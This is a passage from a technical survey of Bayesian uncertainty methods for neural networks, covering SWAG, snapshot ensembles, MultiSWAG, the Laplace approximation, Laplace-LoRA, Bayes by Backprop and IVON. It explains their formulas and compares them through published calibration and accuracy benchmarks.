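| Ordinary SGD | 4.79 | 0.796 | 4.78 | 0.872 | 15.61 | 1.131 |
| SWA | 6.84 | 0.668 | 6.05 | 0.868 | 14.13 | 1.005 |
| SWA with Monte Carlo dropout | 5.74 | 0.650 | – | – | 14.21 | 0.991 |
| SWA with temperature scaling | 2.20 | 0.613 | 1.83 | 0.823 | 13.71 | 0.971 |
| SWAG | 1.13 | 0.608 | 2.79 | 0.821 | 10.17 | 0.871 |

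On familiar data, SWAG is far better calibrated than an ordinary network, but only about as good as temperature scaling, which needs a single pass per prediction. Temperature scaling had the lower ECE on both ImageNet networks that Maddox and colleagues tested. It also had a much lower ECE with a 164-layer network on CIFAR-100 (1.75% against SWAG's 5.87%), although SWAG had a slightly lower NLL there. SWAG's clearest advantage is on STL-10, where temperature scaling barely helped, but SWAG was still poorly calibrated there, with an ECE of 10%.

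SWAG was less impressive at detecting unfamiliar classes. Maddox and colleagues trained networks on five of the ten CIFAR-10 classes and measured how much the entropy of the predictions differed between those classes and the other five. SWAG scored 3.31, barely more than an ordinary network's 3.14, and dropout scored 3.04.

With the 164-layer network on CIFAR-100, a single SWAG model had an NLL of 0.660, compared with 0.692 for a deep ensemble of three ordinary networks and 0.648 for an ensemble of five. SWAG therefore came close to the five-network ensemble while using a fifth of the training compute.

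Much of this improvement comes from averaging the weights rather than from the Gaussian. On the same network, the NLL fell from 0.947 with ordinary SGD to 0.737 with SWA and 0.660 with SWAG, so SWA alone provided 73% of the improvement. A fairer test would have compared SWAG with an ensemble of SWA networks. *Uncertainty-Aware Natural Language Inference with Stochastic Weight Averaging* (2023) treats SWA as the baseline that SWAG has to beat to justify its extra computation.

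Temperature scaling would probably narrow the gap too. In *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning*, Ashukha, Molchanov and colleagues (2020) argue that researchers should compare log-likelihoods only after choosing the best temperature for each method. When they did this, ordinary networks came much closer to approximate Bayesian methods, including SWAG.

### Snapshot ensembles

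A simpler method is to save the weights at several times during one training run and average the predictions of the resulting networks. Maddox and colleagues tried this with the same weights they had used to fit the Gaussian. On CIFAR-100, the averaged predictions had a better NLL than SWAG for one older architecture (0.898 against 0.948) but a much worse NLL for the two larger networks (0.766 against 0.608 for the wide residual network, for example).

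Snapshot ensembles change the learning rate so that the saved networks differ more. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, divide training into M cycles. At step t of a cycle with L steps, counting from zero, the learning rate is

α(t) = (α₀ / 2) · (cos(πt / L) + 1)

The learning rate starts each cycle at α₀ and falls almost to zero, which lets the network settle into a minimum. Huang and colleagues save the weights at that point and then reset the rate to α₀, which knocks the network out of the minimum. With 300 epochs, six cycles and α₀ = 0.2, for example, the rate falls to 0.1 after 25 epochs and is close to zero after 50.

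The ensemble takes the same training compute as one network, 100 GPU-hours in the running example. It needs M copies of the weights and up to M passes per prediction, so with six snapshots it uses much less storage and prediction compute than SWAG, which needs 22 copies and 30 passes.

With a 100-layer network on CIFAR-100, the snapshot ensemble had a 17.4% error rate, compared with 19.3% for an ordinary network. Saving networks from a run with a normal learning-rate schedule gave no improvement. Six networks trained from scratch on the same total training budget reached only 18.4%, apparently because 50 epochs are too few for a large network. On ImageNet, two cycles reduced the error from 24.0% to 23.3%, but three cycles gave almost no gain.

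In a test with a smaller network on CIFAR-100, the snapshot ensemble was about as accurate as two independently trained networks. The snapshots also seem to come from different minima, because the error usually rose partway along the straight line from an earlier snapshot's weights to the last one's. But they are less independent than separate runs, since each snapshot starts from the previous one. Huang and colleagues measured error rates but not calibration, so their results show only that the snapshots make usefully different mistakes.

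### MultiSWAG

SWAG describes a single mode, while a deep ensemble covers several modes with one point in each. Wilson and Izmailov (2020), in *Bayesian Deep Learning and a Probabilistic Perspective of Generalization*, combined the two in MultiSWAG. It runs SWAG separately from several random starts and gives the resulting Gaussians equal weight:

q(w) = (1/M) Σ N(w; w̄ₘ, Σₘ)

where w̄ₘ and Σₘ are the mean and covariance from run m. Training takes about as long as for a deep ensemble, so five runs need about 500 GPU-hours. But Wilson and Izmailov drew 20 samples from each Gaussian, which makes 100 passes per prediction. With K = 20, five runs also store 110 copies of the weights.

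Wilson and Izmailov tested MultiSWAG on CIFAR-10 images with 16 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. On heavily blurred images, it had a much lower NLL than a deep ensemble, even when both used many independent runs. On lightly blurred images, it helped mainly when there were few runs. The other corruptions showed similar trends.

The same paper also tests MultiSWA, which averages the predictions of one SWA network from each run. MultiSWA beat the deep ensemble with the same number of passes per prediction, so part of MultiSWAG's advantage comes from better individual members and does not require sampling. For a system that makes many predictions, MultiSWA is probably more practical than MultiSWAG.

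MultiSWAG's gain over SWAG shows how much uncertainty SWAG misses by fitting its Gaussian around a single mode. In an earlier test, Maddox and colleagues reduced the NLL on CIFAR-100 from 0.660 to 0.618 by combining three SWAG models. Drawing more samples from one Gaussian would probably not have achieved this, because the NLL of a similar network had already levelled off at about 30 samples.

Wilson and Izmailov found the same pattern in a small regression problem, where they could compute the Bayesian average almost exactly. A deep ensemble's predictions quickly moved closer to that average as they added networks. Drawing more samples from a single-mode variational approximation made almost no difference, and its predictions remained overconfident between clusters of data. SWAG is also limited to a single mode, though it was not the method tested here.

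### Use on fine-tuned models

Storing 22 copies of a large language model is rarely practical, but SWAG can be applied to only a small set of weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), for example, fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights fixed, so SWAG can be applied to those matrices alone. If they have 10 million weights at four bytes each, 22 copies need less than 1 GB. Most language models also don't use batch normalisation, so there are no averages to recompute. Each sample still needs its own pass through the full model.

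*Gaussian Stochastic Weight Averaging for Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2024) tested this combination on multiple-choice questions. The combination's accuracy and calibration were competitive with those of more computationally demanding methods, including a LoRA version of the Laplace approximation, which fits a Gaussian using the curvature of the loss. The paper attributes the better accuracy to averaging the weights and covering several modes, and the better calibration to sampling from the Gaussian. This agrees with the image results, where SWA improved the NLL but sometimes made the ECE worse.

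The theory is weaker for language models because people usually fine-tune them with Adam, which adjusts the step size of each weight separately and so changes how much each weight varies during training. Mandt and colleagues showed that the best such adjustment divides each weight's step by the variance of its gradient noise, whereas Adam divides it by roughly the square root of the average squared gradient. Maddox and colleagues used SGD in almost all of their experiments and left Adam for future work.

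By 2026, SWAG had become a baseline for newer methods. *Calibrating Scientific Foundation Models with Inference-Time Stochastic Attention* (2026) compares LoRA versions of SWAG and MultiSWAG with stochastic attention, which adds randomness to a model's attention layers at prediction time. Stochastic attention gave narrower prediction intervals than SWAG in all 20 paired runs and narrower intervals than MultiSWAG in all eight, but its averaged predictions were slightly less accurate than those of either method.

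## The Laplace approximation around a trained network

Like SWAG, the Laplace approximation fits a Gaussian around a single solution. SWAG needs weights from several points in training, but the Laplace approximation takes the Gaussian's width from the curvature of the loss at the final weights. Users can therefore apply it to a finished network, even one somebody else trained.

Pierre-Simon Laplace published the idea in 1774, and David MacKay applied it to neural networks in 1992. The full curvature matrix of a modern network is far too large to store, so the method became popular again only after researchers found compact approximations to the matrix. *Laplace Redux* (Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues, 2021) reviews and compares these variants and introduces a PyTorch library for them. It argues that people avoided the method because they wrongly believed it was slow, hard to implement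 or inaccurate. *laplax* (2025) offers a similar library for JAX.

### From curvature to a Gaussian

By Bayes' rule, the log posterior equals log p(D | w) + log p(w), up to a constant. Training a classifier on the negative log-likelihood (NLL) with weight decay maximises exactly this sum, because weight decay corresponds to a Gaussian prior centred on zero. The trained weights w\* should therefore sit at or near a peak of the posterior. A second-order expansion around the peak gives

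log p(w | D) ≈ log p(w\* | D) − ½ (w − w\*)ᵀ H (w − w\*)

The first-order term is zero because the gradient is zero at a peak. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the negative log posterior at w\*. Exponentiating the right-hand side gives a Gaussian with mean w\* and covariance H⁻¹, so the weights are more uncertain in directions where the loss curves less.

The Hessian has one part from the prior and one from the data:

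H = λI + Σₙ (curvature of −log p(yₙ | xₙ, w) at w\*)

Here λ is the prior precision, the inverse of the prior variance. In the one-weight model from the discussion of dropout, N observations give a curvature of N + 1, so the Laplace variance is 1/(N + 1). This is exact because the log posterior in that model is quadratic. The data part of the curvature grows with every example, so the Gaussian narrows as data accumulate, which does not happen with dropout at a fixed rate.

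A deep network's log posterior is not quadratic, so the Gaussian fits only near w\*. *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) warns that it can be poor in regions of high curvature. The Hessian can also have negative curvature in some directions, as Maddox and colleagues found, and this would mean a negative variance. Most implementations therefore use the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, whose curvature is never negative:

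G = Σₙ Jₙᵀ Λₙ Jₙ

Jₙ contains the derivatives of the logits for example n with respect to the weights, and Λₙ is the curvature of the loss with respect to those logits. The matrix built from Jₙ and Λₙ leaves out the second derivatives of the network. For the usual losses it equals the Fisher information, and it is often called that in this literature.

### Storing the curvature

A network with a million weights has a curvature matrix with 10¹² entries, which take up 4 terabytes at four bytes each. Inverting it would take on the order of 10¹⁸ operations. Three substitutes for the full matrix are common.

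The diagonal version keeps one number per weight and treats all weights as independent. MacKay had advised against it.

Kronecker-factored approximate curvature (KFAC) treats different layers as independent but keeps correlations within a layer. Take the weight from input i to output k and the weight from input j to output l of the same layer. KFAC approximates their entry in the curvature matrix as

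Aᵢⱼ · Gₖₗ

where Aᵢⱼ is the average product of inputs i and j, and Gₖₗ is the average product of the loss gradients at outputs k and l. This assumes that the layer's inputs are independent of the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs then needs two matrices of a million entries each instead of one matrix of 10¹².

The last-layer version applies the Gaussian to the final layer and leaves all earlier weights fixed. If that layer turns 512 features into ten logits, it has 5,120 weights and a full curvature matrix of about 26 million entries, which is easy to store. With KFAC, the same layer needs about 262,000 entries. Gillis and Trappenberg consider the last-layer variants the most practical.

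| Curvature over all layers | NLL | AUROC on unfamiliar images | Prediction time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal | 0.302 | 0.832 | 29.5 s |
| KFAC | 0.282 | 0.836 | 30.6 s |
| Full | 0.285 | 0.876 | 62.8 s |

These figures from Daxberger and colleagues are for a small convolutional network trained on pictures of clothing. KFAC matched the full matrix on NLL with half the prediction time, but the full matrix was clearly better at detecting unfamiliar images. In their wider comparison, diagonal versions did significantly worse than KFAC.

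### Predictions from a linearised network

The obvious way to predict is to sample weights from the Gaussian and run the network with each sample, as SWAG does. This often works badly here. The Gauss–Newton matrix ignores the network's own second derivatives, so it is the exact curvature of a simpler model, in which the logits are a linear function of the weights:

f(x, w) ≈ f(x, w\*) + J(x)(w − w\*)

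A Gaussian fitted to the linear model can put considerable probability on weights that would give the real network a high loss. Most implementations therefore predict with the linear model too. Its outputs (logits in classification) follow a Gaussian with mean f(x, w\*) and covariance J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ. In regression, adding the noise variance to this covariance gives the predictive distribution without sampling.

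The drawback is that J(x) has to be recomputed for every input, which normally takes one backward pass per output. The last-layer version avoids these backward passes because the logits are already linear in the last layer's weights. The linearisation is then exact, and J(x) consists of features that the network computes anyway.

A classifier still has to turn uncertain logits into probabilities. With two classes and a logit of mean m and variance v, the probit approximation gives

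p ≈ sigmoid( m / √(1 + πv/8) )

The name comes from the probit function, the cumulative Gaussian distribution, which closely resembles the sigmoid and makes the average solvable. A logit of 3 with no variance gives a probability of 0.95. If the variance is 4, dividing the logit by √(1 + 4π/8) ≈ 1.60 reduces it to 1.87 and the probability to 0.87.

Shrinking the logit works like temperature scaling with a separate temperature for each input. The temperature in this example is 1.60, and inputs with more uncertain logits get a higher one. The logit keeps its sign, so a two-class network's accuracy cannot change.

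With more classes, the extended probit formula divides each logit by a square root that depends on that logit's variance. This can change the order of the classes, and it ignores correlations between logits. For instance, if uncertainty moves all the logits up and down together, the probabilities do not change, but the formula still flattens them. Sampling the logits from their joint Gaussian avoids this problem and takes little time, because it does not require running the network again. Even so, Daxberger and colleagues found the probit version the best choice for the last-layer method.

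### Confidence far from the data

Most classifiers use ReLU units, so they divide the input space into a finite number of regions and are linear in each. If one multiplies an input by an ever larger number δ, it eventually stays in a single region, and the network's logits then grow in proportion to δ. Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that the confidence of such a network therefore approaches 1 in almost every direction, however little the input resembles the training data. Temperature scaling only slows this down, because it divides the growing logits by a constant.

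Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that for two classes a Gaussian over the last layer alone is enough to prevent this. The standard deviation of the logit also grows in proportion to δ, so the two effects balance. Suppose the logit has mean 3δ and standard deviation 2δ. The confidence is 0.87 at δ = 1 and 0.92 at δ = 10, and it never rises much above that. Without the Gaussian, it would be 0.95 at δ = 1 and practically 1 at δ = 10. In general, the limit is at most

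sigmoid( ‖w\*‖ / √(πs²/8) )

where ‖w\*‖ is the length of the last layer's weight vector and s² is the smallest variance of the Gaussian in any direction.

The theorem guarantees that the limit is below 1, but not that it is as low as 0.5, the appropriate confidence for an entirely unfamiliar input. A larger prior variance lowers the limit but also lowers confidence on familiar inputs. Kristiadi and colleagues therefore chose the prior variance to give a low NLL on held-out data and high entropy on random noise images.

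The table shows their networks' average confidence in percent. The noise images are uniform noise multiplied by 2,000. The all-layer version uses KFAC.

| Training data | Test images | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Last-layer Laplace | All-layer Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Digits | 99.2 | 99.5 | 98.4 | 92.9 |
| MNIST | Scaled noise | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 55.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 97.1 | 95.4 | 92.8 | 86.5 |
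| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 62.5 | 54.6 | 45.9 | 43.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaled noise | 98.7 | 98.4 | 17.4 | 61.8 |

On CIFAR-10, the last-layer version brought the confidence on noise close to 10%, the level of a random guess, but on MNIST it failed completely. This failure does not contradict the proof, which covers only two classes, and even there the limit can be very close to 1. With two classes of MNIST digits, the method did reduce the confidence from 100% to 67.5% on noise scaled by 100.

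Noise multiplied by 2,000 is also not a real image, since pixel values have a fixed range. The theorem gives no guarantee for unfamiliar images within that range. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence fell on house numbers but also on familiar images, and the AUROC for telling them apart rose only from 95.8% to 96.4%, compared with 96.1% for temperature scaling.

The last-layer version also has the main limitation of last-layer dropout. If the fixed earlier layers give two images the same features, both images get the same predictive distribution, whatever the Gaussian.

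### Cost and benchmark results

Fitting the last-layer version takes one pass over the training data after training. If the 100 GPU-hours in the running example cover 100 epochs, this adds less than one GPU-hour. Kristiadi and colleagues fitted it on CIFAR-10 in 23 seconds. Predictions for the whole test set took 1.7 seconds, compared with 1.2 for the ordinary network and 151 for the all-layer KFAC version with 20 weight samples.

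Daxberger and colleagues likewise measured a negligible overhead for their default, a last-layer version with KFAC and the probit formula. Ensembles, variational learning and a sampling method took two to five times as long as an ordinary network. SWAG took almost twice as long to train and, with 30 samples, more than ten times as long to predict.

The results come from image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and are averaged over three sets of unfamiliar images. The second Laplace version in the table uses the full curvature matrix of the last layer, computed from the training labels instead of the model's own predictions.

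| Method | Average confidence on unfamiliar images | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 76.1% | 92.1% |
| Deep ensemble (five networks) | 65.4% | 94.0% |
| SWAG | 68.1% | 91.3% |
| Last-layer Laplace, default | 69.0% | 92.2% |
| Last-layer Laplace, full matrix | 55.7% | 92.4% |

Both Laplace versions lowered the confidence but hardly improved detection. On MNIST their AUROC was slightly below the ordinary network's (96.2% and 96.4% against 96.5%), while the ensemble reached 97.5%. The Laplace Gaussian covers only one mode, compared with the ensemble's five. Daxberger and colleagues think covering only one mode may matter less in practice than one would expect, but in these tests only the ensemble clearly improved detection. One can also fit a Laplace Gaussian around each member of an ensemble, though this again requires training several networks.

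On familiar data, the default version had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of the methods tested and was as accurate as the ordinary network. The full-matrix version did best on rotated digits and corrupted photographs, but its calibration was slightly worse on familiar images. Daxberger and colleagues also tested realistic shifts, such as tissue slides from new hospitals and product reviews by new customers. On these, the default version was much better calibrated than the ordinary networks and about as well calibrated as ensembles and temperature scaling. This is a modest result, since temperature scaling is even simpler than the Laplace approximation.

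For an already trained network, applying the Gaussian to only the last layer usually worked better than applying it to all layers, which tended to cause underfitting.

### Choosing the prior precision

In directions where the data give the loss no curvature, the Laplace variance is 1/λ, so it depends only on the prior precision λ. Large networks have many such directions. Suppose an input's logit has mean 3 and varies one-for-one with a weight that the data leave undetermined. For the same trained network and data, λ = 1 gives the logit a variance of 1 and a predicted probability of 0.93, while λ = 0.01 gives a variance of 100 and a probability of 0.62.

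In principle, the weight decay used in training determines λ, but people usually choose λ after training, often because doing so gives better predictions and sometimes because they do not know the original weight decay. Strictly speaking, the trained weights are then no longer at the peak of the posterior.

One can choose λ by minimising the NLL on held-out data, as with a temperature. The Laplace approximation also offers a way that uses only the training data, which is to maximise the evidence, p(D):

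log p(D) ≈ log p(D | w\*) + log p(w\*) + (P/2) log 2π − ½ log det H

P is the number of weights that the Gaussian covers. A very large λ makes the trained weights implausible under the prior, which lowers the second term. A very small λ spreads the prior over so many other weight settings that the evidence falls too. The best value lies in between. Most other approximate methods have no comparable estimate of the evidence. Some researchers also use the evidence to update λ during training, but Daxberger and colleagues found this reliable only when the Gaussian covers all layers.

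### Laplace-LoRA

The full curvature matrix of a language model with 7 billion weights would have about 5 × 10¹⁹ entries. In *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, Yang, Robeyns and colleagues (2023) fitted the Gaussian only to the LoRA matrices, which have about 6 million weights in their version of LLaMA2-7B. They fine-tuned the model as usual, then added the Laplace approximation.

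Even KFAC is too large here without further approximation. A LoRA matrix with 4,096 inputs and 8 outputs has 32,768 weights, but its larger KFAC factor is 4,096 × 4,096, or 16.8 million entries. Yang and colleagues therefore built a low-rank approximation of this factor incrementally, so they never had to hold the full matrix in memory.

The tests used six sets of common-sense questions with a few fixed answers. The table gives the ECE, in percent, on five of them after 5,000 training steps. The prior precision was set using the model evidence, and the ensemble has three separately fine-tuned models.

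| Dataset | Ordinary | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all LoRA weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (small) | 31.2 | 29.4 | 24.7 | 22.8 | 2.1 |
| Winogrande (medium) | 23.0 | 22.2 | 17.9 | 22.6 | 7.4 |
| ARC-Easy | 13.4 | 12.4 | 9.9 | 11.6 | 5.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 16.1 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 15.8 | 6.4 |
| BoolQ | 4.0 | 4.1 | 3.5 | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The ordinary fine-tuned model was severely overconfident on the small Winogrande set. Each question has two possible answers, so giving each answer 50% probability yields an NLL of 0.69. The model was right 67% of the time but had an NLL of 3.15, because it assigned probabilities near 1 to many wrong answers. Laplace-LoRA reduced the NLL to 0.60 without noticeably changing accuracy. With the same 67% accuracy, a constant confidence of 67% would give an NLL of 0.63, so most of the improvement came from removing the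 overconfidence, and only a little from assigning higher confidence to easier questions.

Temperature scaling also removes overconfidence well. To compare it with the Laplace approximation, Yang and colleagues held out a fifth of the training data to choose the temperature and the prior precision. The table gives the ECE in percent.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Temperature scaling | Laplace, last layer | Laplace, all LoRA weights |
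|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande (small) | 30.8 | 12.8 | 11.6 | 7.8 |
| Winogrande (medium) | 24.9 | 6.3 | 3.8 | 4.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 26.1 | 4.6 | 5.6 | 7.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 8.9 | 4.7 | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 9.8 | 7.2 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| BoolQ | 7.4 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 |

The full method still had the lower ECE on five of the six datasets and the lower NLL on all six, but the differences in NLL were small. On the small Winogrande set, temperature scaling reduced the NLL from 2.75 to 0.68, and Laplace-LoRA reduced it to 0.66.

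The two tables also show that the results depend heavily on the prior precision. On the medium Winogrande set, the last-layer version had an ECE of 22.6% when the prior precision was chosen using the evidence and 3.8% when it was chosen using held-out data. The runs differ in training data and stopping point, but the ordinary model's ECE was similar in both. The last-layer version's weak results in the first table therefore probably came more from a badly chosen prior precision than from the restriction to one layer.

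Yang and colleagues also tested the model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA on other questions. On ARC-Challenge, which is fairly similar to OpenBookQA, Laplace-LoRA lowered the ECE from 22.2% to 8.8%, while an ensemble reached 18.5%. On law questions, Laplace-LoRA lowered the ECE only from 35.2% to 24.7%, and its NLL was 1.74, worse than the 1.39 from giving all four answers equal probability. The comparison did not include temperature scaling.

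Fitting the Gaussian used 1–5% more memory than fine-tuning alone. Yang and colleagues refitted it ten times in each run, which took about 10% more time, and they estimate that a single fit would add about 1%. Predictions are also slower, because the Gaussian covers many layers and each input needs backward passes through the model. This is manageable with four possible answers, but generating free text would be far too slow if it needed a separate backward pass for each of tens of thousands of possible tokens at every step.

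Approximations that needed less computation did not work as well. Diagonal curvature gave no consistent improvement in ECE or NLL. The probit formula was considerably worse than sampling the logits, and Yang and colleagues suspect this is because it ignores correlations.

### Work since Laplace-LoRA

Laplace-LoRA has become a standard baseline. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (2026) includes it in a benchmark for models that handle text and images, and *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) builds on it for models that need not generate text from left to right. Other researchers have applied the Laplace approximation to reward models, which score a language model's answers.

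Critics have mostly objected to the extra memory and computation. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) notes that the method needs memory for the KFAC factors and backward passes at prediction time. *Improving LoRA with Variational Learning* (2025) also describes the KFAC approximation as an overhead, and adds that the method improves accuracy only slightly. Both papers, like *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026), propose learning the distribution during fine-tuning instead.

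*Prior Predictive Matching for Bayesian LoRA* (Kuśmierczyk, de Souza da Silva and Sendera, 2026) estimates the prior precision before fine-tuning, from the pretrained model's errors on the new training data. If a single change to the weights would correct the errors on many different examples, that change should be large, so the prior should be wide. The estimator measures this by comparing the errors on pairs of examples with the gradients for the same pairs. It needs no held-out data or fine-tuned model.

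LoRA multiplies two matrices and scales the product by α/r, where r is the rank and α a constant. If every entry of both matrices has prior variance σ², each entry of the product has variance rσ⁴ before scaling and

θ = α²σ⁴ / r

after it. To second order, the prior affects the model's predictions only through θ. The prior precision is 1/σ² = α/√(θr), so once the data have fixed θ, raising the rank from 4 to 16 halves the right precision, and nobody has to search again.

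On RoBERTa-large, a 2019 text model with about 355 million weights, Kuśmierczyk and colleagues report better NLL and calibration than with ordinary fine-tuning or a precision chosen using the evidence. The derivation expands the network around the pretrained weights, so it assumes that fine-tuning changes the model only slightly.

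## Variational learning of a weight distribution during training

Variational learning can fit the same kind of Gaussian as the Laplace approximation, but it does so while the network trains. Training adjusts the mean and variance of each weight. The means can therefore move to a region where the network still performs well when its weights vary somewhat, which is not possible when the Gaussian is added after training.

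### The evidence lower bound

Training maximises

ELBO = E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL[ q(w) ‖ p(w) ]

where q(w) is the Gaussian, E_q the average over weights drawn from it, D the training data and p(w) the prior. ELBO stands for evidence lower bound, because this quantity never exceeds the log evidence, log p(D). The gap between them is exactly KL[ q(w) ‖ p(w | D) ], the divergence between the Gaussian and the posterior. Since log p(D) does not depend on q, raising the bound always brings the Gaussian closer to the posterior by this measure, even though nobody can compute the posterior itself. Monte Carlo dropout has the same objective with a different q(w).

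The first term rewards weights that fit the data. It averages over draws from the Gaussian, so a wide Gaussian scores well only where the loss is flat. The second term penalises distance from the prior. For one weight with mean m and standard deviation σ, and a prior centred on zero with standard deviation s, it is

KL = log(s/σ) + (m² + σ²) / (2s²) − ½

The m² term is ordinary weight decay. The logarithmic term grows without limit as σ approaches zero, which stops the Gaussian from collapsing to a point.

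In the one-weight model from the discussion of dropout, where the prior is a standard Gaussian and all N observations equal 1, the bound is

−(N/2) · [(1 − m)² + σ²] − ½(m² + σ²) + log σ + constant

The objective is highest at m = N/(N + 1) and σ² = 1/(N + 1), the mean and variance of the exact posterior. Without the KL term, the best σ would be zero.

The posterior is usually not Gaussian, and the variational and Laplace approximations then differ. If the Gaussian q treats the weights as independent, the best 1/σ² for each weight is the curvature averaged over q, whereas Laplace uses the curvature at one point.

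### Bayes by Backprop

Hinton and van Camp suggested this kind of training in 1993. Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, turned it into an algorithm that works with ordinary backpropagation, which they called Bayes by Backprop. Nobody can compute the average in the first term exactly for a deep network, so the algorithm estimates it by drawing weights at random:

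w = μ + σε, with σ = log(1 + e^ρ)

Here ε is drawn from a standard Gaussian separately for each weight, and training adjusts μ and ρ. The formula for σ keeps it positive. Because all the randomness is in ε, the chain rule applies to μ and σ. If G is the gradient of the loss with respect to w, the data term contributes G to the gradient for μ and εG to the gradient for σ. Backpropagation already computes G, so the method needs no new kind of gradient.

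The method needs two parameters per weight, so a network with 25 million weights has 50 million parameters. Blundell and colleagues report that each training iteration took about twice as long as with dropout.

A bigger problem is noise in the gradient for σ. Suppose that at a weight's mean the loss has slope 2 and curvature 1, and that σ = 0.2. A draw of ε = 1.5 then gives a gradient for σ of 3.45, and ε = −1.5 gives −2.55. The average over all draws is only 0.2, while the standard deviation is about 2, so it takes about 100 draws to reduce the noise in their average to the size of the true gradient. A larger batch does not help much if all its examples share one draw of the weights, as they normally do.

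On MNIST digits, with 1,200 units in each of two layers, Bayes by Backprop had an error rate of 1.32%, against 1.36% for dropout and 1.88% for ordinary training. That result required a prior that mixed a wide and a very narrow Gaussian. With a plain Gaussian prior, the error was 2.04%, worse than with ordinary training. Under the learned distribution, most weights were close to pure noise. When Blundell and colleagues set the 95% of weights with the smallest ratio of mean to standard deviation to zero, the error rose only from 1.24% to 1.29%.

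In a simulated game of deciding which mushrooms to eat, the learned uncertainty helped an agent explore. An agent that always chose the best-looking action ate nothing for about 1,000 steps, while one that drew its weights from the learned Gaussian tried both eating and not eating from the start and soon made almost no mistakes.

The method was less successful with large networks. In *Variational Bayesian Last Layers* (Harrison, Willes and Snoek, 2024), it matched or beat an ordinary network's negative log-likelihood (NLL) on all six small regression datasets. With a wide residual network on CIFAR-100, it did worse than the ordinary network, with an NLL of 1.61 against 0.94 and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 12.7% against 10.7%. Harrison and colleagues suspect the KL term was too strong in the image tests. Many researchers have found that giving this term less weight improves predictions,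 although the objective is then no longer the evidence lower bound for the original model.

### IVON: reading the variances from the optimiser

In *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024) set out to disprove the belief that variational learning cannot work at scale. Their optimiser, Improved Variational Online Newton (IVON), replaces Adam and learns a Gaussian distribution over the weights, treating each weight as independent. VOGN, an earlier method in the same family, gave good results but needed the squared gradient of each example, which nearly doubled training time in their tests. IVON avoids this requirement by using only the ordinary batch gradient.

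Each step works as follows, with all operations applied to each weight separately:

1. Draw one weight setting, w = m + σε.
2. Compute the gradient ĝ of the average batch loss at w.
3. Estimate the curvature: ĥ = ĝ · (w − m) / σ²
4. Update the running average of the gradient: g ← β₁g + (1 − β₁)ĝ
5. Update the running average of the curvature: h ← β₂h + (1 − β₂)ĥ + ½(1 − β₂)²(h − ĥ)² / (h + δ)
6. Move the mean: m ← m − α(ḡ + δm) / (h + δ)
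7. Set the standard deviation: σ ← 1 / √(N(h + δ))

Here α is the learning rate, δ the weight decay and N the number of training examples. ḡ is g corrected for starting at zero.

Step 3 works because the gradient changes with distance from the mean, and the rate of change is the curvature. With the earlier slope of 2, curvature of 1 and σ of 0.2, ε = 1.5 gives ĥ = 17.25 and ε = −1.5 gives −12.75. The average over all draws is 1, the true curvature. Single estimates are extremely noisy, so β₂ has to be close to one, typically 0.99999, which averages over roughly the last 100,000 steps.

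A negative ĥ could push h below zero and make the variance meaningless. The last term in step 5 prevents this by keeping h + δ from falling below half its previous value in one step. Step 6 then divides the gradient by the curvature, as in Newton's method, without the square root that Adam takes.

Step 7 also narrows the Gaussian as the amount of data grows. In the one-weight model, the curvature h is 1 and the matching weight decay δ is 1/N, so σ² = 1/(N + 1), which is again the exact posterior variance.

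IVON still has two parameters per weight, but σ follows directly from h. Adam also stores two running averages besides the weights, so IVON needs about the same memory. Shen and colleagues describe IVON's computational requirements as nearly identical to those of AdamW, a common variant of Adam. Training a small image classifier took 0.38 hours with either method. However, their description understates the difference for GPT-2, a language-model architecture from 2019. With 125 million weights, training took 18.5 hours with IVON and 15.0 with AdamW; with 355 million, it took 44.7 and 37.5. IVON thus took 19–23% longer and used 6–17% more memory. Shen and colleagues think the additional sampling and unoptimised code may be responsible. At that rate, the running example would take about 120 GPU-hours instead of 100, still far below the 500 for a five-member ensemble.

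The variances also depend on the starting value of h. After 100,000 steps, the length of the GPT-2 runs, that value still has a weight of about 37% in the running average. In a test on CIFAR-10, a starting value of 0.5 gave an accuracy of 92.7% and an ECE of 0.7%. A value of 5 gave 92.3% and 3.3%, and a value of 0.01 gave 86.7% and 10.2%. Users may therefore have to tune the starting value, much like a dropout rate.

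### IVON on ImageNet, GPT-2 and CIFAR-10

The ImageNet test used a 50-layer residual network with about 26 million weights. "Mean" sets each weight to its mean and takes one pass per prediction, and "64 samples" averages the predictions from 64 sets of weights drawn from the Gaussian.

| Training method | Accuracy | NLL | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 75.2% | 1.018 | 6.6% |
| SGD | 76.6% | 0.917 | 3.8% |
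| IVON, mean | 77.3% | 0.884 | 3.5% |
| IVON, 64 samples | 77.5% | 0.869 | 2.2% |

SGD is the stronger baseline, though Shen and colleagues say that another setting might have brought AdamW closer to it. IVON was 0.8 percentage points more accurate than SGD, and most of that gain did not require sampling. Averaging the samples produced most of the improvement in calibration. The comparison did not include temperature scaling, which might well have removed much of the difference in ECE. The network also had an unusual normalisation layer, because IVON does not work well with batch normalisation, which most such networks use.

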